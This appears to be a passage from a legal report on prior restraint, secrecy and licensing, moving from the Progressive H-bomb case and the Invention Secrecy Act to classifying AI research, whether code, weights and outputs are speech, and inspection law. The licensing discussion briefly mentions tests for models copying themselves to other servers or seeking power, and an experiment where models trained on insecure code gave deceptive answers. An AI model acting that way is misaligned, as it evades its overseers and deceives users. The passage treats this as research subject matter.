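In February 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer, finished an article on the hydrogen bomb for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin. Morland and the editors thought official secrecy kept citizens out of the nuclear weapons debate without making those citizens safer. They asked the Department of Energy to check the article's technical facts. The department answered that a significant part of the article was secret and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine decided to publish anyway, and on 8 March the government sued.

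Under the Atomic Energy Act, all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons is "restricted data" from the moment it exists, unless officials declassify it. Lawyers call such knowledge born secret. Unlike most government secrets, it doesn't need an official to classify it, so even a physicist who has never seen a government paper can create it by working something out. The Act forbids anyone to disclose restricted data with reason to believe that it will injure the United States or help a foreign nation, and lets the government ask a court for an injunction.

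In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), federal judge Robert Warren granted an injunction against the technical parts of Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb. To his knowledge, no American court had stopped a publication in this way before. Warren found that the article could help a medium-sized country develop the bomb faster by steering it away from dead ends, though he did not think it would let anyone build one in a basement, since building a bomb takes a large industry and many skilled people. Morland said he had used only public sources, but Warren replied that choosing and combining scattered facts takes skill, and he found that some of the key concepts had not appeared in public at all.

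Warren's main argument was about what he called the disparity of risk between two possible mistakes. If he wrongly stopped the article, the magazine and its readers would lose an important right, but a later court could restore it. If he wrongly allowed it, the result might be "thermonuclear annihilation for us all", which no court could undo.

The comparison has the same weakness as the *Dennis* formula, but to a greater degree, because it ignores how likely each outcome is. An injunction was certain to silence the magazine, whereas the article could cause a nuclear war only if a foreign government read it, built the weapon over some years and then used it.

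Judge Warren had better grounds for distinguishing the Pentagon Papers case. The Papers described events at least three years old, while Morland's article described how a hydrogen bomb worked. Congress had also authorised injunctions in the Atomic Energy Act, which partly met Justices White and Marshall's objection in the earlier case that Congress had not authorised the courts to block publication.

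Warren was still reluctant to rule. The Federation of American Scientists had urged the parties to settle out of court and warned that similar disputes could arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA. Warren offered the parties a panel of two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer to negotiate the deletions. They did not agree to it, and he issued the injunction.

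The injunction lasted about six months. While the appeal was pending, a Madison newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter about the bomb's design, and the government dropped its case, as Mark and Scher recount. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October without ruling on the law (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979). *The Progressive* ran Morland's article in its November issue.

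Parker (2009) writes in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* that Warren's opinion still serves as a precedent on classified information. It is a weak precedent because a trial judge's opinion binds no other court and the Supreme Court has never ruled on the born-secret rule. The case also shows that an injunction can work badly against knowledge that outsiders can reconstruct. Warren's order bound only one magazine and its staff, and the government's lawsuit revealed that Morland had got something right. Since then, only India and North Korea have claimed to have tested a hydrogen bomb, and nobody has shown that the article helped either.

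### Secrecy orders on inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government, without going to court, forbid inventors to disclose their inventions. The Patent Office screens every application for inventions that might affect national security and sends those it flags to a defence agency. If the head of the agency decides that disclosure would be "detrimental to national security", the Patent Office must issue a secrecy order, according to its notice in the Federal Register (2025). The applicant then gets no patent and may not tell anyone about the invention without permission. The maximum penalty is two years in prison and a $10,000 fine, according to *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951*, a guide by the law firm Sierra IP Law.

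An order lasts a year in peacetime, but the agency can have it renewed indefinitely. During a national emergency declared by the president, it stays in force until six months after the emergency ends. Inventors can claim compensation, but they have to prove their losses, which is hard because they could not show the invention to customers or investors.

At the end of fiscal 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force, according to Patent Office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The government imposed 356 new orders that year, nearly three times as many as the year before, and lifted 40. A video, *Your patent sucks*, gives a total of 6,543 for fiscal 2025. Most orders cover inventions that the government made or paid for. Private inventors received none in 2024 and 18 in 2025.

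Those few raise the hardest constitutional question, because the information never belonged to the government. In *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, Nestor (2026) argues that the Act as a whole may be valid because some inventions would meet the test for a prior restraint, but that a private inventor could have a strong case against a particular order. The agencies' current list of sensitive subjects is classified, but the 1971 version, since released, included solar generators and inflatable boats.

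No court has decided the question, partly because inventors have difficulty suing both during and after a secrecy order. While an order is in force, the inventor can hardly discuss the invention in open court, and the government can invoke its privilege to withhold state secrets. In *Damnjanovic v. United States Department of the Air Force* (2015), the inventors of a defence against heat-seeking missiles sued after the government had lifted their order. The court dismissed their free speech claim because the injury was in the past. Nestor proposes that courts preserve an inventor's right to sue until the order ends.

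The Act leaves a large gap for catastrophic risk because it applies only to people who seek a patent. A scientist who posts a discovery online without filing for one is outside it. In 1978, the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, used the Act to have a secrecy order placed on a cipher device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin. The government lifted the order within months, after protests from universities. A committee of academics and officials then recommended that researchers voluntarily send papers on cryptography to the NSA before publication.

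### Classifying AI research

Mark and Scher (2025) consider extending the approach of the Atomic Energy Act to artificial intelligence, comparing computer chips to fissile material and algorithmic advances to nuclear science. Licensing rules, which raise their own free speech questions, could keep a company from releasing a dangerous model, but they would not stop others from using a published discovery to build one. Under a classification scheme, agencies could declare certain kinds of AI research secret, even if a university or company had done the work, and the law would punish publication as it punishes other disclosures of classified information.

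In 1940 Leo Szilard and other physicists began voluntarily withholding papers that could help Germany build an atomic bomb. One paper reported measurements showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of, so secrecy may have slowed their programme considerably. But Szilard only had to persuade a small group of physicists, many of whom knew one another and feared the same enemy. Voluntary secrecy would probably be harder to arrange among AI researchers, who work in many countries and often post results online before any journal has seen them.

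Mark and Scher concede that the First Amendment protects academic research and probably, to a lesser degree, commercial research. Labelling a paper secret may not itself restrain anyone, but an order enforcing the label would be what they call a classic prior restraint, which has to meet Stewart's test. They see no clear precedent for such an order against a speculative danger, even an existential one. In September 2025, they noted that the government had direct evidence of what nuclear weapons could do but no comparable demonstration for AI. They also concede that prosecution is difficult because a public trial can reveal more secrets than the original leak.

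A born-secret rule for AI would also cover much harmless work, because the same training method can improve both a translation tool and a system that designs pathogens. It could hide research that other scientists need to make models safer. A narrower law would let officials classify a specific result, with written reasons and an expiry date, and require them to defend the decision in court within days.

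The government has more freedom to restrict publication when it pays for research or gives someone access to secrets. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced an agreement that required a former CIA officer to submit his writing for review before publication. Congress could write similar terms into contracts for sensitive AI work. But those terms would bind only the people who signed them, and private companies do much of the leading research with their own money.

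### Can a slow danger be immediate?

Stewart's test is hardest to meet when a danger develops gradually or experts dispute it. A published idea might take ten years to become a weapon, or never become one.

One argument for counting such dangers as immediate is that publishing a method ends control over it at once and permanently, even if the harm comes much later. Warren reasoned along these lines when he found that the article would cause immediate damage by speeding up other countries' weapons programmes. Mark and Scher also point to *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let Congress forbid training terrorist groups even in peaceful ways of resolving disputes, without requiring the government to show that an attack was imminent. But that case concerned a criminal law, and the government needs a stronger justification to stop publication in advance.

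Stewart required harm that was both immediate and irreparable, and the argument against Warren's reading is that the first requirement adds nothing if every irreversible disclosure counts as immediate. Requiring immediacy makes the government use other remedies when it has time for them, such as guarding materials, preparing vaccines or replacing a weak cipher. Official forecasts of harm have also been unreliable. Erwin Griswold, who argued the Pentagon Papers case for the government, wrote in 1989 that he had never seen any trace of a threat to national security from the papers' publication. Under Stewart's test, harm must *surely* follow, and a court can hardly conclude that it will when qualified experts disagree. Warren himself remarked that "wise, intelligent, patriotic individuals" held opposite views on Morland's article.

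The second argument is closer to the precedents, but it could still cover some slow catastrophes. A judge could ask how much work a reader would still have to do before being able to cause harm. A tested recipe for a pathogen that a small laboratory could follow in weeks would resemble the troopship's sailing date, even if nobody knew when someone would use it, but a paper that made AI training somewhat cheaper would not, even if it eventually contributed to a disaster. Warren was probably wrong under this test, because a country that read the article would still have needed an industry to build the bomb. No court has adopted the test, and it would not settle a dispute among experts about whether a recipe works.

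### The cryptography request of December 2026

In 2026 AI models began to produce research results that a government might want to keep secret. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described new attacks on two cryptographic algorithms. The attacks did not affect systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green welcomed such work (quoted in Willison, 2026). The world was already moving to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, and Green thought there could be no better time to find out which of the new schemes were weak.

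Over the following months, researchers at Anthropic and at OpenAI each found flaws in the mathematics behind some internet encryption, and both companies told the government. On 3 December the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and to confine further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) dates the request to some weeks earlier. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reported a request to pause, and said it was unclear whether every company had complied. The agency disputed such reports on 8 December, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

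The companies announced no pause. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new post-quantum standards. It said both companies would finish moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned. They had consulted the government on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods and did not name the affected algorithms.

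Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, argued that week for careful disclosure without slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she reasons that nobody can assume a discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If a rival finds the same flaw, a pause leaves defenders knowing less than the attacker. The NSA's reported concern also has some merit, because a method stored on a company's servers can be stolen, and VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal this one. Warning the public while withholding the method is a sensible compromise for a few months, but it becomes harder to defend if users delay replacing their systems because nobody will tell them exactly what is broken.

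The government would have struggled to obtain an injunction under Stewart's test, which requires that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. The NSA called the discoveries a significant threat, but a statement it issued the same day with two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026).

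### When a request becomes coercion

Governments often ask people not to publish dangerous knowledge instead of ordering them not to. Officials need a statute or other legal authority to issue an order, and the recipient can challenge it in court. They generally need no special authority to make a request, which the recipient may refuse. In December 2011, a US biosecurity advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details of experiments that had made bird flu spread between ferrets through the air. The journals waited while scientists and officials argued. The board changed its advice after seeing revised papers, and the journals published both in 2012.

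A request becomes unlawful when officials back it with a threat. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of "objectionable" books, thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers then visited to ask what the distributors had done in response. The Supreme Court treated this as a system of prior restraint, even though the commission had no power to ban a book.

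The leading modern case is *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo, who headed New York's financial regulator, allegedly told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would be less interested in pursuing their breaches of insurance law if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices unanimously allowed the association's free speech claim to go ahead. Officials may criticise and persuade, but they may not make a statement that a reasonable person would understand as a threat of government action to punish or suppress speech. Courts consider:

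- the official's wording and tone;
- whether the official has regulatory power over the recipient;
- whether the recipient took the statement as a threat;
- whether the official mentioned consequences for refusing.

No single factor is decisive. A plaintiff who wins on this point may still get no damages. In 2025, an appeals court held that Vullo had immunity because the law was unclear when she acted.

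No threat has been reported in connection with the cryptography request, and the companies had gone to the government themselves, so the request looks like persuasion. The NSA's power over the companies is the less certain factor. VandeHei reports that the agency examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He says the arrangement is "like a secret regulatory regime", though he approves of it. If officials can delay a company's next product, even a polite request may carry an implied threat.

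A court may never review a government request that a company withhold research. A company that wants good relations with the government has little reason to sue, and its researchers and the wider public would have trouble bringing a case. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court held that social media users lacked standing because they could not show that official pressure, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused the removal of their posts. Congress could require agencies to record any request to withhold research and report it to a committee with access to classified information. Officials could still make requests quickly, and someone outside the agency would have a chance to object.

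## Licensing AI models when code and outputs may be speech

A government that cannot keep an AI method secret could still control the models companies build with it by requiring approval before release. Drug makers and reactor operators already need such approval, but they cannot claim that licensing restricts their speech. An AI developer might be able to, by arguing that the First Amendment protects the source code engineers write to train and run a model, the model weights (the numbers the model learns in training), or the outputs people read. If a court accepted any of these arguments, it could treat the licensing requirement as a prior restraint.

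### What code tells people and what it does

In the 1990s the US government controlled encryption software under its arms export rules, so anyone who wanted to put such software online needed a licence. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued for the right to publish the source code of his encryption program, Snuffle. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and its neighbours, held that the rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The majority reasoned that people can read source code, and that cryptographers used it to state their ideas precisely and check each other's work. The dissenting judge thought encryption code was a tool, regardless of how academics used it. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules and the rehearing never took place.

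The Sixth Circuit went further in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor's challenge to the same rules. It compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate, and held that the First Amendment protects all source code. A court considers what the code does on a computer only when deciding whether the government may restrict it.

*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, had posted it online despite a federal law against distributing such tools. The Second Circuit treated code as speech when a programmer uses it to explain something to another programmer, but not when it commands a computer. Congress had restricted the program because it could unlock discs, so the court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law.

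### Files that print a gun

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for making guns on a 3D printer, including a single-shot plastic pistol called the Liberator. Federal officials ordered the files offline in 2013 under export rules, and the company sued. The two sides settled, but *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) recounts that New Jersey's attorney general sent the company a cease-and-desist letter in 2018. The state then made it a crime to give code for printing a gun to anyone in New Jersey except a licensed manufacturer.

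On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit, whose rulings bind federal courts in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, upheld the dismissal of Defense Distributed's lawsuit. Judge Krause's opinion, attached to the company's *Unopposed Application for an Extension of Time* (2026), accepts that code can be speech but requires a challenger to show that the restricted use communicates ideas. Under her opinion, the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code. Krause rejected the comparison with a musical score because a score has no purely functional use, whereas code can carry out a task without communicating anything. She also borrowed an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who observed that robbing a bank is a good way to teach someone how to rob a bank.

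Under this test, a judge looks at the type of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, the code's purpose, and what it communicates, if anything. Defense Distributed lost because its complaint hardly addressed these points. The organization asserted that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value "in the abstract", and turned down the trial judge's offer to let it add detail. The court therefore never decided whether files for printing guns are speech.

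Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reads the ruling as improving technology companies' chances of winning protection for their code, provided judges find it expressive enough. The company has asked the Supreme Court to take the case, according to The Firearm Blog's *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*. The company argues that other appeals courts considered what code does only at a later stage of the analysis. The order matters because a developer that fails at the threshold loses without the government having to justify its law, while in the Sixth Circuit the government would have to satisfy at least intermediate scrutiny.

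### Are model weights speech?

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that engineers write to train and run a model, but not the model's weights. Engineers discuss algorithms and write them in Python, a programming language that people can read, but nobody discusses trillions of weights one by one. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, and say the Ninth Circuit refused to protect object code in *Bernstein*.

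That misreads *Bernstein*. As the Third Circuit points out, the *Bernstein* court expressed no opinion on object code because it had no evidence about how people might use it to express themselves. In *Corley*, the Second Circuit presumed that even object code is protected when one programmer uses it to communicate with another. Mark and Scher's conclusion is still probably right, but the Third Circuit's test supports it better. Weights mostly instruct a machine, and a customer who downloads them wants to run the model, not learn what its developer thinks.

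xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, answers this in its lawsuit against Colorado. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) argues that developers' judgments become part of a model's weights. xAI gives the example of a developer from Oklahoma City who dislikes the Denver Nuggets and trains a model on data that favours a rival team's star. The model then names that star as the best basketball player in the world, so in xAI's view the weights carry the developer's opinion even though nobody could read it in them.

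This argument works best for views that a developer chose to instil. It is much weaker for a dangerous ability that emerged unintentionally in training, such as skill at designing pathogens. Engineers also make choices when they design a car engine, which was Krause's example of building something with no message. A university that releases a small model's weights so other researchers can study how it works has a better claim, because the release is part of a scientific exchange. A licensing law could avoid most such claims by covering only frontier models and letting approved researchers examine the weights.

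### The dispute over outputs

A chatbot's answers look far more like speech than its weights do. In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib argues that nobody with constitutional rights is speaking when a model produces text, because the model has no rights and its developer, who built it to produce almost any text, did not intend the particular answer. Salib accepts that restricting outputs can burden people who want to read them, but thinks the Constitution protects that interest less than speech itself. He also argues that safety rules have to cover outputs, since a model does harm largely through the information it gives people or the instructions it sends to machines, and that courts would strike down many of those rules if they applied strict scrutiny.

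Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson take the opposite view in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023). They agree that a model has no rights, and they give some weight to the rights of its creators, but they rely mainly on users' rights to receive information and to express themselves with a model. In 2026 TechFreedom, a technology policy group in Washington, also based its argument on the rights of listeners and users. The leading precedent is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The law violated the First Amendment rights of the Americans who wanted to read the material, even though the foreign senders had no such rights.

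Salib's theory is weakest for ordinary political uses. Suppose a law barred chatbots from helping anyone write criticism of the president. A person who asks a model for a leaflet, edits the draft and hands it out is plainly speaking, and a court would want to apply its strictest test to that law. The need for safety rules also explains why someone might want outputs to be unprotected, but it is not evidence that they are.

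The case for listeners and users is weakest when it treats useful information as speech just because someone wants it. In *Lamont*, the propaganda that people wanted to receive had been written by other people. Mark and Scher think outputs are probably protected when a person uses a model as a tool, but they point out that hearing a tree fall does not make the crash speech. The Third Circuit made a related distinction in the gun file case. Courts have treated an encyclopaedia of mushrooms as pure expression, but an aeronautical chart as a product, more like a compass, because pilots rely on it without engaging with anyone's ideas. A model that explains the history of smallpox resembles the encyclopaedia, while one that guides a novice step by step through a laboratory procedure is closer to the chart, even though it works entirely in words.

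Both theories also need to account for agents, models that act by sending commands to other software. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000), the Second Circuit denied First Amendment protection to trading signals that customers were meant to follow mechanically. A command that breaks into a hospital's network has an even weaker claim to protection, since no person has to read it.

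Courts have said little about chatbots so far. In May 2025, in a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character Technologies over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech. But she let the company invoke its users' right to receive that output.

### xAI's lawsuit against Colorado

In 2024 Colorado passed a law on AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. It required developers to use reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", which included unlawful differences in outcome that nobody intended. Penalties ran up to $20,000 per violation. xAI sued on 9 April 2026, before the law took effect.

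The company argued that every choice it makes in developing Grok is expressive, and that the law would force it to retrain the model to reflect the state's views on race and fairness. It also cited *Lamont* to argue that users would lose answers they had a right to receive. The law exempted systems that widen a pool of applicants to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, and xAI called this exemption viewpoint discrimination. It argued that the law's disclosure duties compelled speech. It also claimed that the law was too vague, denied equal protection, and regulated business outside Colorado.

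The viewpoint claim is the strongest, because a state may not favour one side of a political argument. It would not help a developer much against a rule on pathogens, which favours no side. The claim that every design choice is expressive could be used against many more laws. The complaint counts guardrails, such as filters for bomb-making instructions, among a developer's value judgments. By that reasoning, a law requiring such a filter would regulate speech.

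xAI also called the particulars of how Grok works irrelevant to the lawsuit. A court using the Third Circuit's test would want those particulars. The company's best evidence would probably be Grok's published instructions, which include a direction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they are well substantiated.

The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side two weeks later, with a complaint based on equal protection, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ intervenes in lawsuit challenging Colorado’s algorithmic discrimination law*. Enforcement stopped in late April because the legislature might replace the law, as Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* reported. On 14 May, the governor signed a new act that repealed and rewrote the old provisions, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making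 Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026). Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI act* notes that the new version drops the duty of reasonable care, which was xAI's main target.

The old law therefore never came into force (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*), and the new one starts on 1 January 2027. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) still described the suit as continuing in October. Courts usually dismiss a challenge to a repealed law as moot, so xAI would probably have to challenge the new one to get a ruling on its speech claims.

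A second xAI lawsuit concerns outputs more directly. Minnesota banned AI tools that turn pictures of people into realistic nude images, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued in July 2026, five days before the ban took effect. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a federal judge refused a preliminary injunction on 4 September, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI has appealed.

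### The safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland*

A court that treats a model or its outputs as speech can still uphold a licensing law. The rules for such laws come from a dispute over Maryland's requirement that cinemas submit every film to a board of censors before showing it. Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, showed a film without submitting it. A court convicted him, although the state conceded that the board would have approved the film.

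The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). If the board rejected a film, the cinema had to start a lawsuit, persuade the judge that the board was wrong and wait for as long as the courts took. The Court held that a licensing system for speech must instead include these safeguards:

- The censor must decide within a short, fixed time, and must either grant the licence or go to court.
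- The court must rule promptly, and until it does, any ban may only preserve the existing situation.
- The censor must prove that the law does not protect the film.

Other cases require clear standards. In *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham* (1969), the Court overturned a civil rights minister's conviction for marching without a permit, because the city could refuse permits for reasons as vague as "decency" or "convenience". The encryption rules in *Bernstein* also failed because officials had almost unlimited discretion, applications referred to the president had no deadline, and courts could not review refusals.

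Mark and Scher think a licence for frontier models could avoid these faults. An order classifying research would have to satisfy the strict test from the Pentagon Papers case, whereas a licence lets the developer publish once it meets known conditions. They argue that safety tests mostly target conduct such as power-seeking or helping to build weapons. They contrast this with DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that steers users away from discussing the Tiananmen Square protests. If a court found the tests content-neutral, the safeguards might not be necessary, because the Supreme Court did not require them for permits to hold large events in Chicago's parks.

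But Mark and Scher expect that some tests would depend on what a model's text says, and they advise legislators to assume strong protection. A rule would then need to survive strict scrutiny. They think it could, because *Humanitarian Law Project*, the case on training terrorist groups, required no proof of an imminent attack. They also note that courts have repeatedly upheld restrictions on software, usually because of what the software does.

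### An imagined approval rule

Suppose Congress requires approval before anyone releases a model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. An agency tests whether the model could substantially help a person with no laboratory training make a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. A developer whose model fails may not publish the weights, but may still offer the model on its own servers with filters that block such help. Whether courts upheld this rule would depend on small differences in how it was drafted.

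| Step | Likely to survive | Likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the models | Computing power and tested abilities | The opinions a model expresses |
| Setting the standard | Named abilities and a published test | "Safe and in the public interest" |
| Deciding | A fixed deadline, after which the agency must go to court | No deadline, or one the agency can extend by itself |
| Going to court | The government files, and a judge rules within weeks | The developer must sue and wait |
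| Proving the case | The government shows that the model has the ability | The developer shows that the model is harmless |
| Refusing approval | Blocks only the kind of release that creates the danger | Blocks all access, including by safety researchers |

The first difficulty is the test, because the agency would be looking for text that teaches people something. It could run a trial in which novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks with and without the model, and compare how many succeed. This measures what people can do, but the model would still be helping them by telling them things, so a court might well call the rule content-based. Tests for acts such as breaking into a network or copying the model to another server should get less strict review, since those outputs are commands to computers. Congress could put the two kinds of test in separate provisions, so that if a court struck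 down one, the other could remain in force.

The rule should also let developers choose how to pass. Mark and Scher mention an experiment in which researchers trained models to write insecure code, and some of the models then gave malicious and deceptive answers on unrelated subjects. So if the agency prescribed a training method, a developer could object that the method had changed its model's outputs about politics.

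Licensing deadlines are harder to meet for AI models than for films. In *Teitel Film Corp. v. Cusack* (1968), the Supreme Court rejected a Chicago procedure that could take 50 to 57 days before anyone went to court. Three years later, it upheld a customs law by reading into it a limit of 14 days for officials to start a case and 60 more for the court to finish. A censor can watch a film in an afternoon, but thorough tests of a frontier model may take months. A judge might allow more time because AI models are more complicated, though no precedent guarantees it. It is safer to begin testing during training, so that only the final checks remain when the review period starts. American drug regulators similarly deal with a company well before it applies to sell a drug.

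The law must also specify what happens when the agency misses its deadline. Automatic approval could allow the release of a dangerous model because the agency was short of staff, while an automatic ban is the indefinite delay that *Freedman* forbids. Congress could instead require the agency to ask a judge for a short extension and show what the tests have found so far. The judge would have good reason to grant it if the developer planned to publish the weights, because nobody can recall them afterwards.

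Two parts of Mark and Scher's proposal are in tension over who bears the burden of proof. They want developers to demonstrate safety before release, as drug makers do, but they also say a necessary safeguard is that the government must justify a refusal. The law could reconcile the two by requiring developers to hand over their test results and the government to prove the danger in court. That rule would still be weaker than the one for drugs, because a developer could release a model when the tests were inconclusive.

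*Freedman* also does not settle what the government must prove. Maryland's censors could try to show that a film was obscene, and the First Amendment does not protect obscenity. The First Amendment has no similar exception for a model's dangerous abilities, so Congress would have to write a standard that satisfies strict scrutiny. If that standard also covered models that only explain textbook virology, a prompt hearing would not make it constitutional.

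The licensing rule would also not be narrowly tailored if it blocked one developer's model while anyone could download an equally capable one from abroad. The government would have to show that denying the license still reduced the danger. The agency should therefore be required to review its tests regularly and drop any that cover help people can already get elsewhere.

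## Monitoring, inspection and compulsory disclosure

An agency has to find out who has a technology and what they are doing with it before it can choose a restriction. It cannot license a laboratory or computing cluster it does not know about. It will need the same information later to persuade a court, as the government did with its record on China in the TikTok case. Monitoring also restricts freedom less than a ban, since a company that files a report can carry on working.

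Monitoring, inspection and compulsory disclosure all limit rights. An inspector who enters a laboratory intrudes on its owner's privacy. A rule that makes a company reveal its methods can destroy a trade secret, which American law treats as property. A company that has to publish a report can also object that the government is forcing it to speak.

### When inspectors need a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and it protects business premises as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the owner of an Idaho plumbing and electrical firm refused to admit a workplace safety inspector who had no warrant. The Supreme Court held that the inspector needed one, but made this kind of warrant easier to get than a criminal search warrant. The agency can obtain it without suspecting the firm of a violation, by showing the judge that it chose the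 firm under a general plan with neutral criteria, such as the number of accidents in each industry.

The main exception covers "closely regulated" industries, and the leading case is *New York v. Burger* (1987). Joseph Burger ran a junkyard in Brooklyn. In November 1982, five plainclothes police officers asked to see his licence and his record of the vehicles on the site, and he had neither. They checked serial numbers against a police computer, found stolen cars and parts, and arrested him. A New York statute allowed such inspections without a warrant. The Supreme Court upheld it by six votes to three, reasoning that the owner of a closely regulated business can expect less privacy. Such inspections must still meet three conditions:

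1. The government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry. Car theft had risen in New York, and junkyards were part of the problem.
2. Inspections without a warrant are necessary to make the regulation work. Stolen parts pass through a junkyard quickly, so inspectors need to arrive unannounced.
3. The statute is an adequate substitute for a warrant. It must tell owners that inspections will happen and who may carry them out, and it must limit their time, place and scope.

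Justice Brennan, dissenting in *New York v. Burger*, warned that if junkyards counted as closely regulated, "few businesses will escape such a finding". New York's highest court later refused to apply the warrant exception for closely regulated businesses under the state's own constitution.

The Supreme Court narrowed the exception in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to keep guest records for 90 days and show them to any police officer on demand. An owner who refused could be jailed for up to six months. The Court held, by five votes to four, that except in an emergency or similar situation, a business that refuses an inspection of this kind must be able to get a ruling from a neutral decision-maker before it faces a penalty. JD Supra's *Hotels Need Not Provide Guest Registry* explains that the officer can issue an administrative subpoena on the spot, which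 the hotel can then challenge. An officer who suspects that someone will alter the register in the meantime can guard it.

Los Angeles had argued that hotels were a closely regulated industry. The Court replied that it had recognised only four such industries in 45 years. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, lists them as alcohol, guns, mining and junkyards. Justice Sotomayor added that hotels, unlike those businesses, posed no "clear and significant risk to the public welfare" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *High court strikes down L.A. law on motel, hotel registry inspections*, 2015).

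Laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens fit that description much better than hotels do, and federal rules already let inspectors enter registered ones without notice. Data centres are a harder case because the risk from a frontier model, though it may be large, comes from what the customer does with the chips, and the industry has little history of government oversight. In *Burger* the Court accepted a recent inspection scheme because it saw vehicle dismantling as a new branch of an old, regulated trade. A legislature would be safer requiring warrants to inspect data centres. Under *Barlow's* these warrants are easy to obtain, and a judge can issue one without warning the owner.

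### International inspectors in American plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how these rules work when the inspectors come from abroad. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, which enforces the treaty, sends teams to chemical plants in member countries. The 1998 statute that implements the treaty in the United States governs inspections there, and is the same law under which prosecutors charged Carol Anne Bond.

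Companies that make or use certain chemicals above set quantities report them to the Commerce Department, and the organisation uses those reports to choose plants for routine inspection. The US government then notifies the owner and asks for consent, which the owner may refuse for any reason. If the owner refuses, officials must ask a judge for an administrative warrant, with an affidavit explaining how the organisation chose the plant, what the inspectors want to see and when they will come. If the affidavit is in order, the judge must issue the warrant promptly, and the owner can no longer lawfully keep the inspectors out.

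The treaty also allows challenge inspections, in which one country accuses another of a violation and names a site to inspect, whether or not anyone has reported that site. If the owner of an American site refuses, the statute requires a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. This protection is sensible because the owner is in effect accused of a crime. But the accusing government may be relying on intelligence it will not share, and an American judge might then find too little evidence to issue a warrant. The treaty accommodates this by requiring a country to give the greatest access it can, taking into account its constitutional obligations on searches and property. Nobody knows how well this compromise works, because no country requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years.

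Congress added protections for industry. Samples may not leave the United States for analysis, and a company can claim compensation from the government if an inspector leaks its secrets. An FBI agent accompanies each inspection team, but staff of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies may not join, so they cannot use the visit to look for other violations. Congress also let the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security, which weakens the system because any other country could copy the exception.

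A treaty on AI or pathogens could use most of this procedure. It works best for sites that companies have declared, and relies on a separate, untested mechanism for secret sites.

### Bulk surveillance in the European courts

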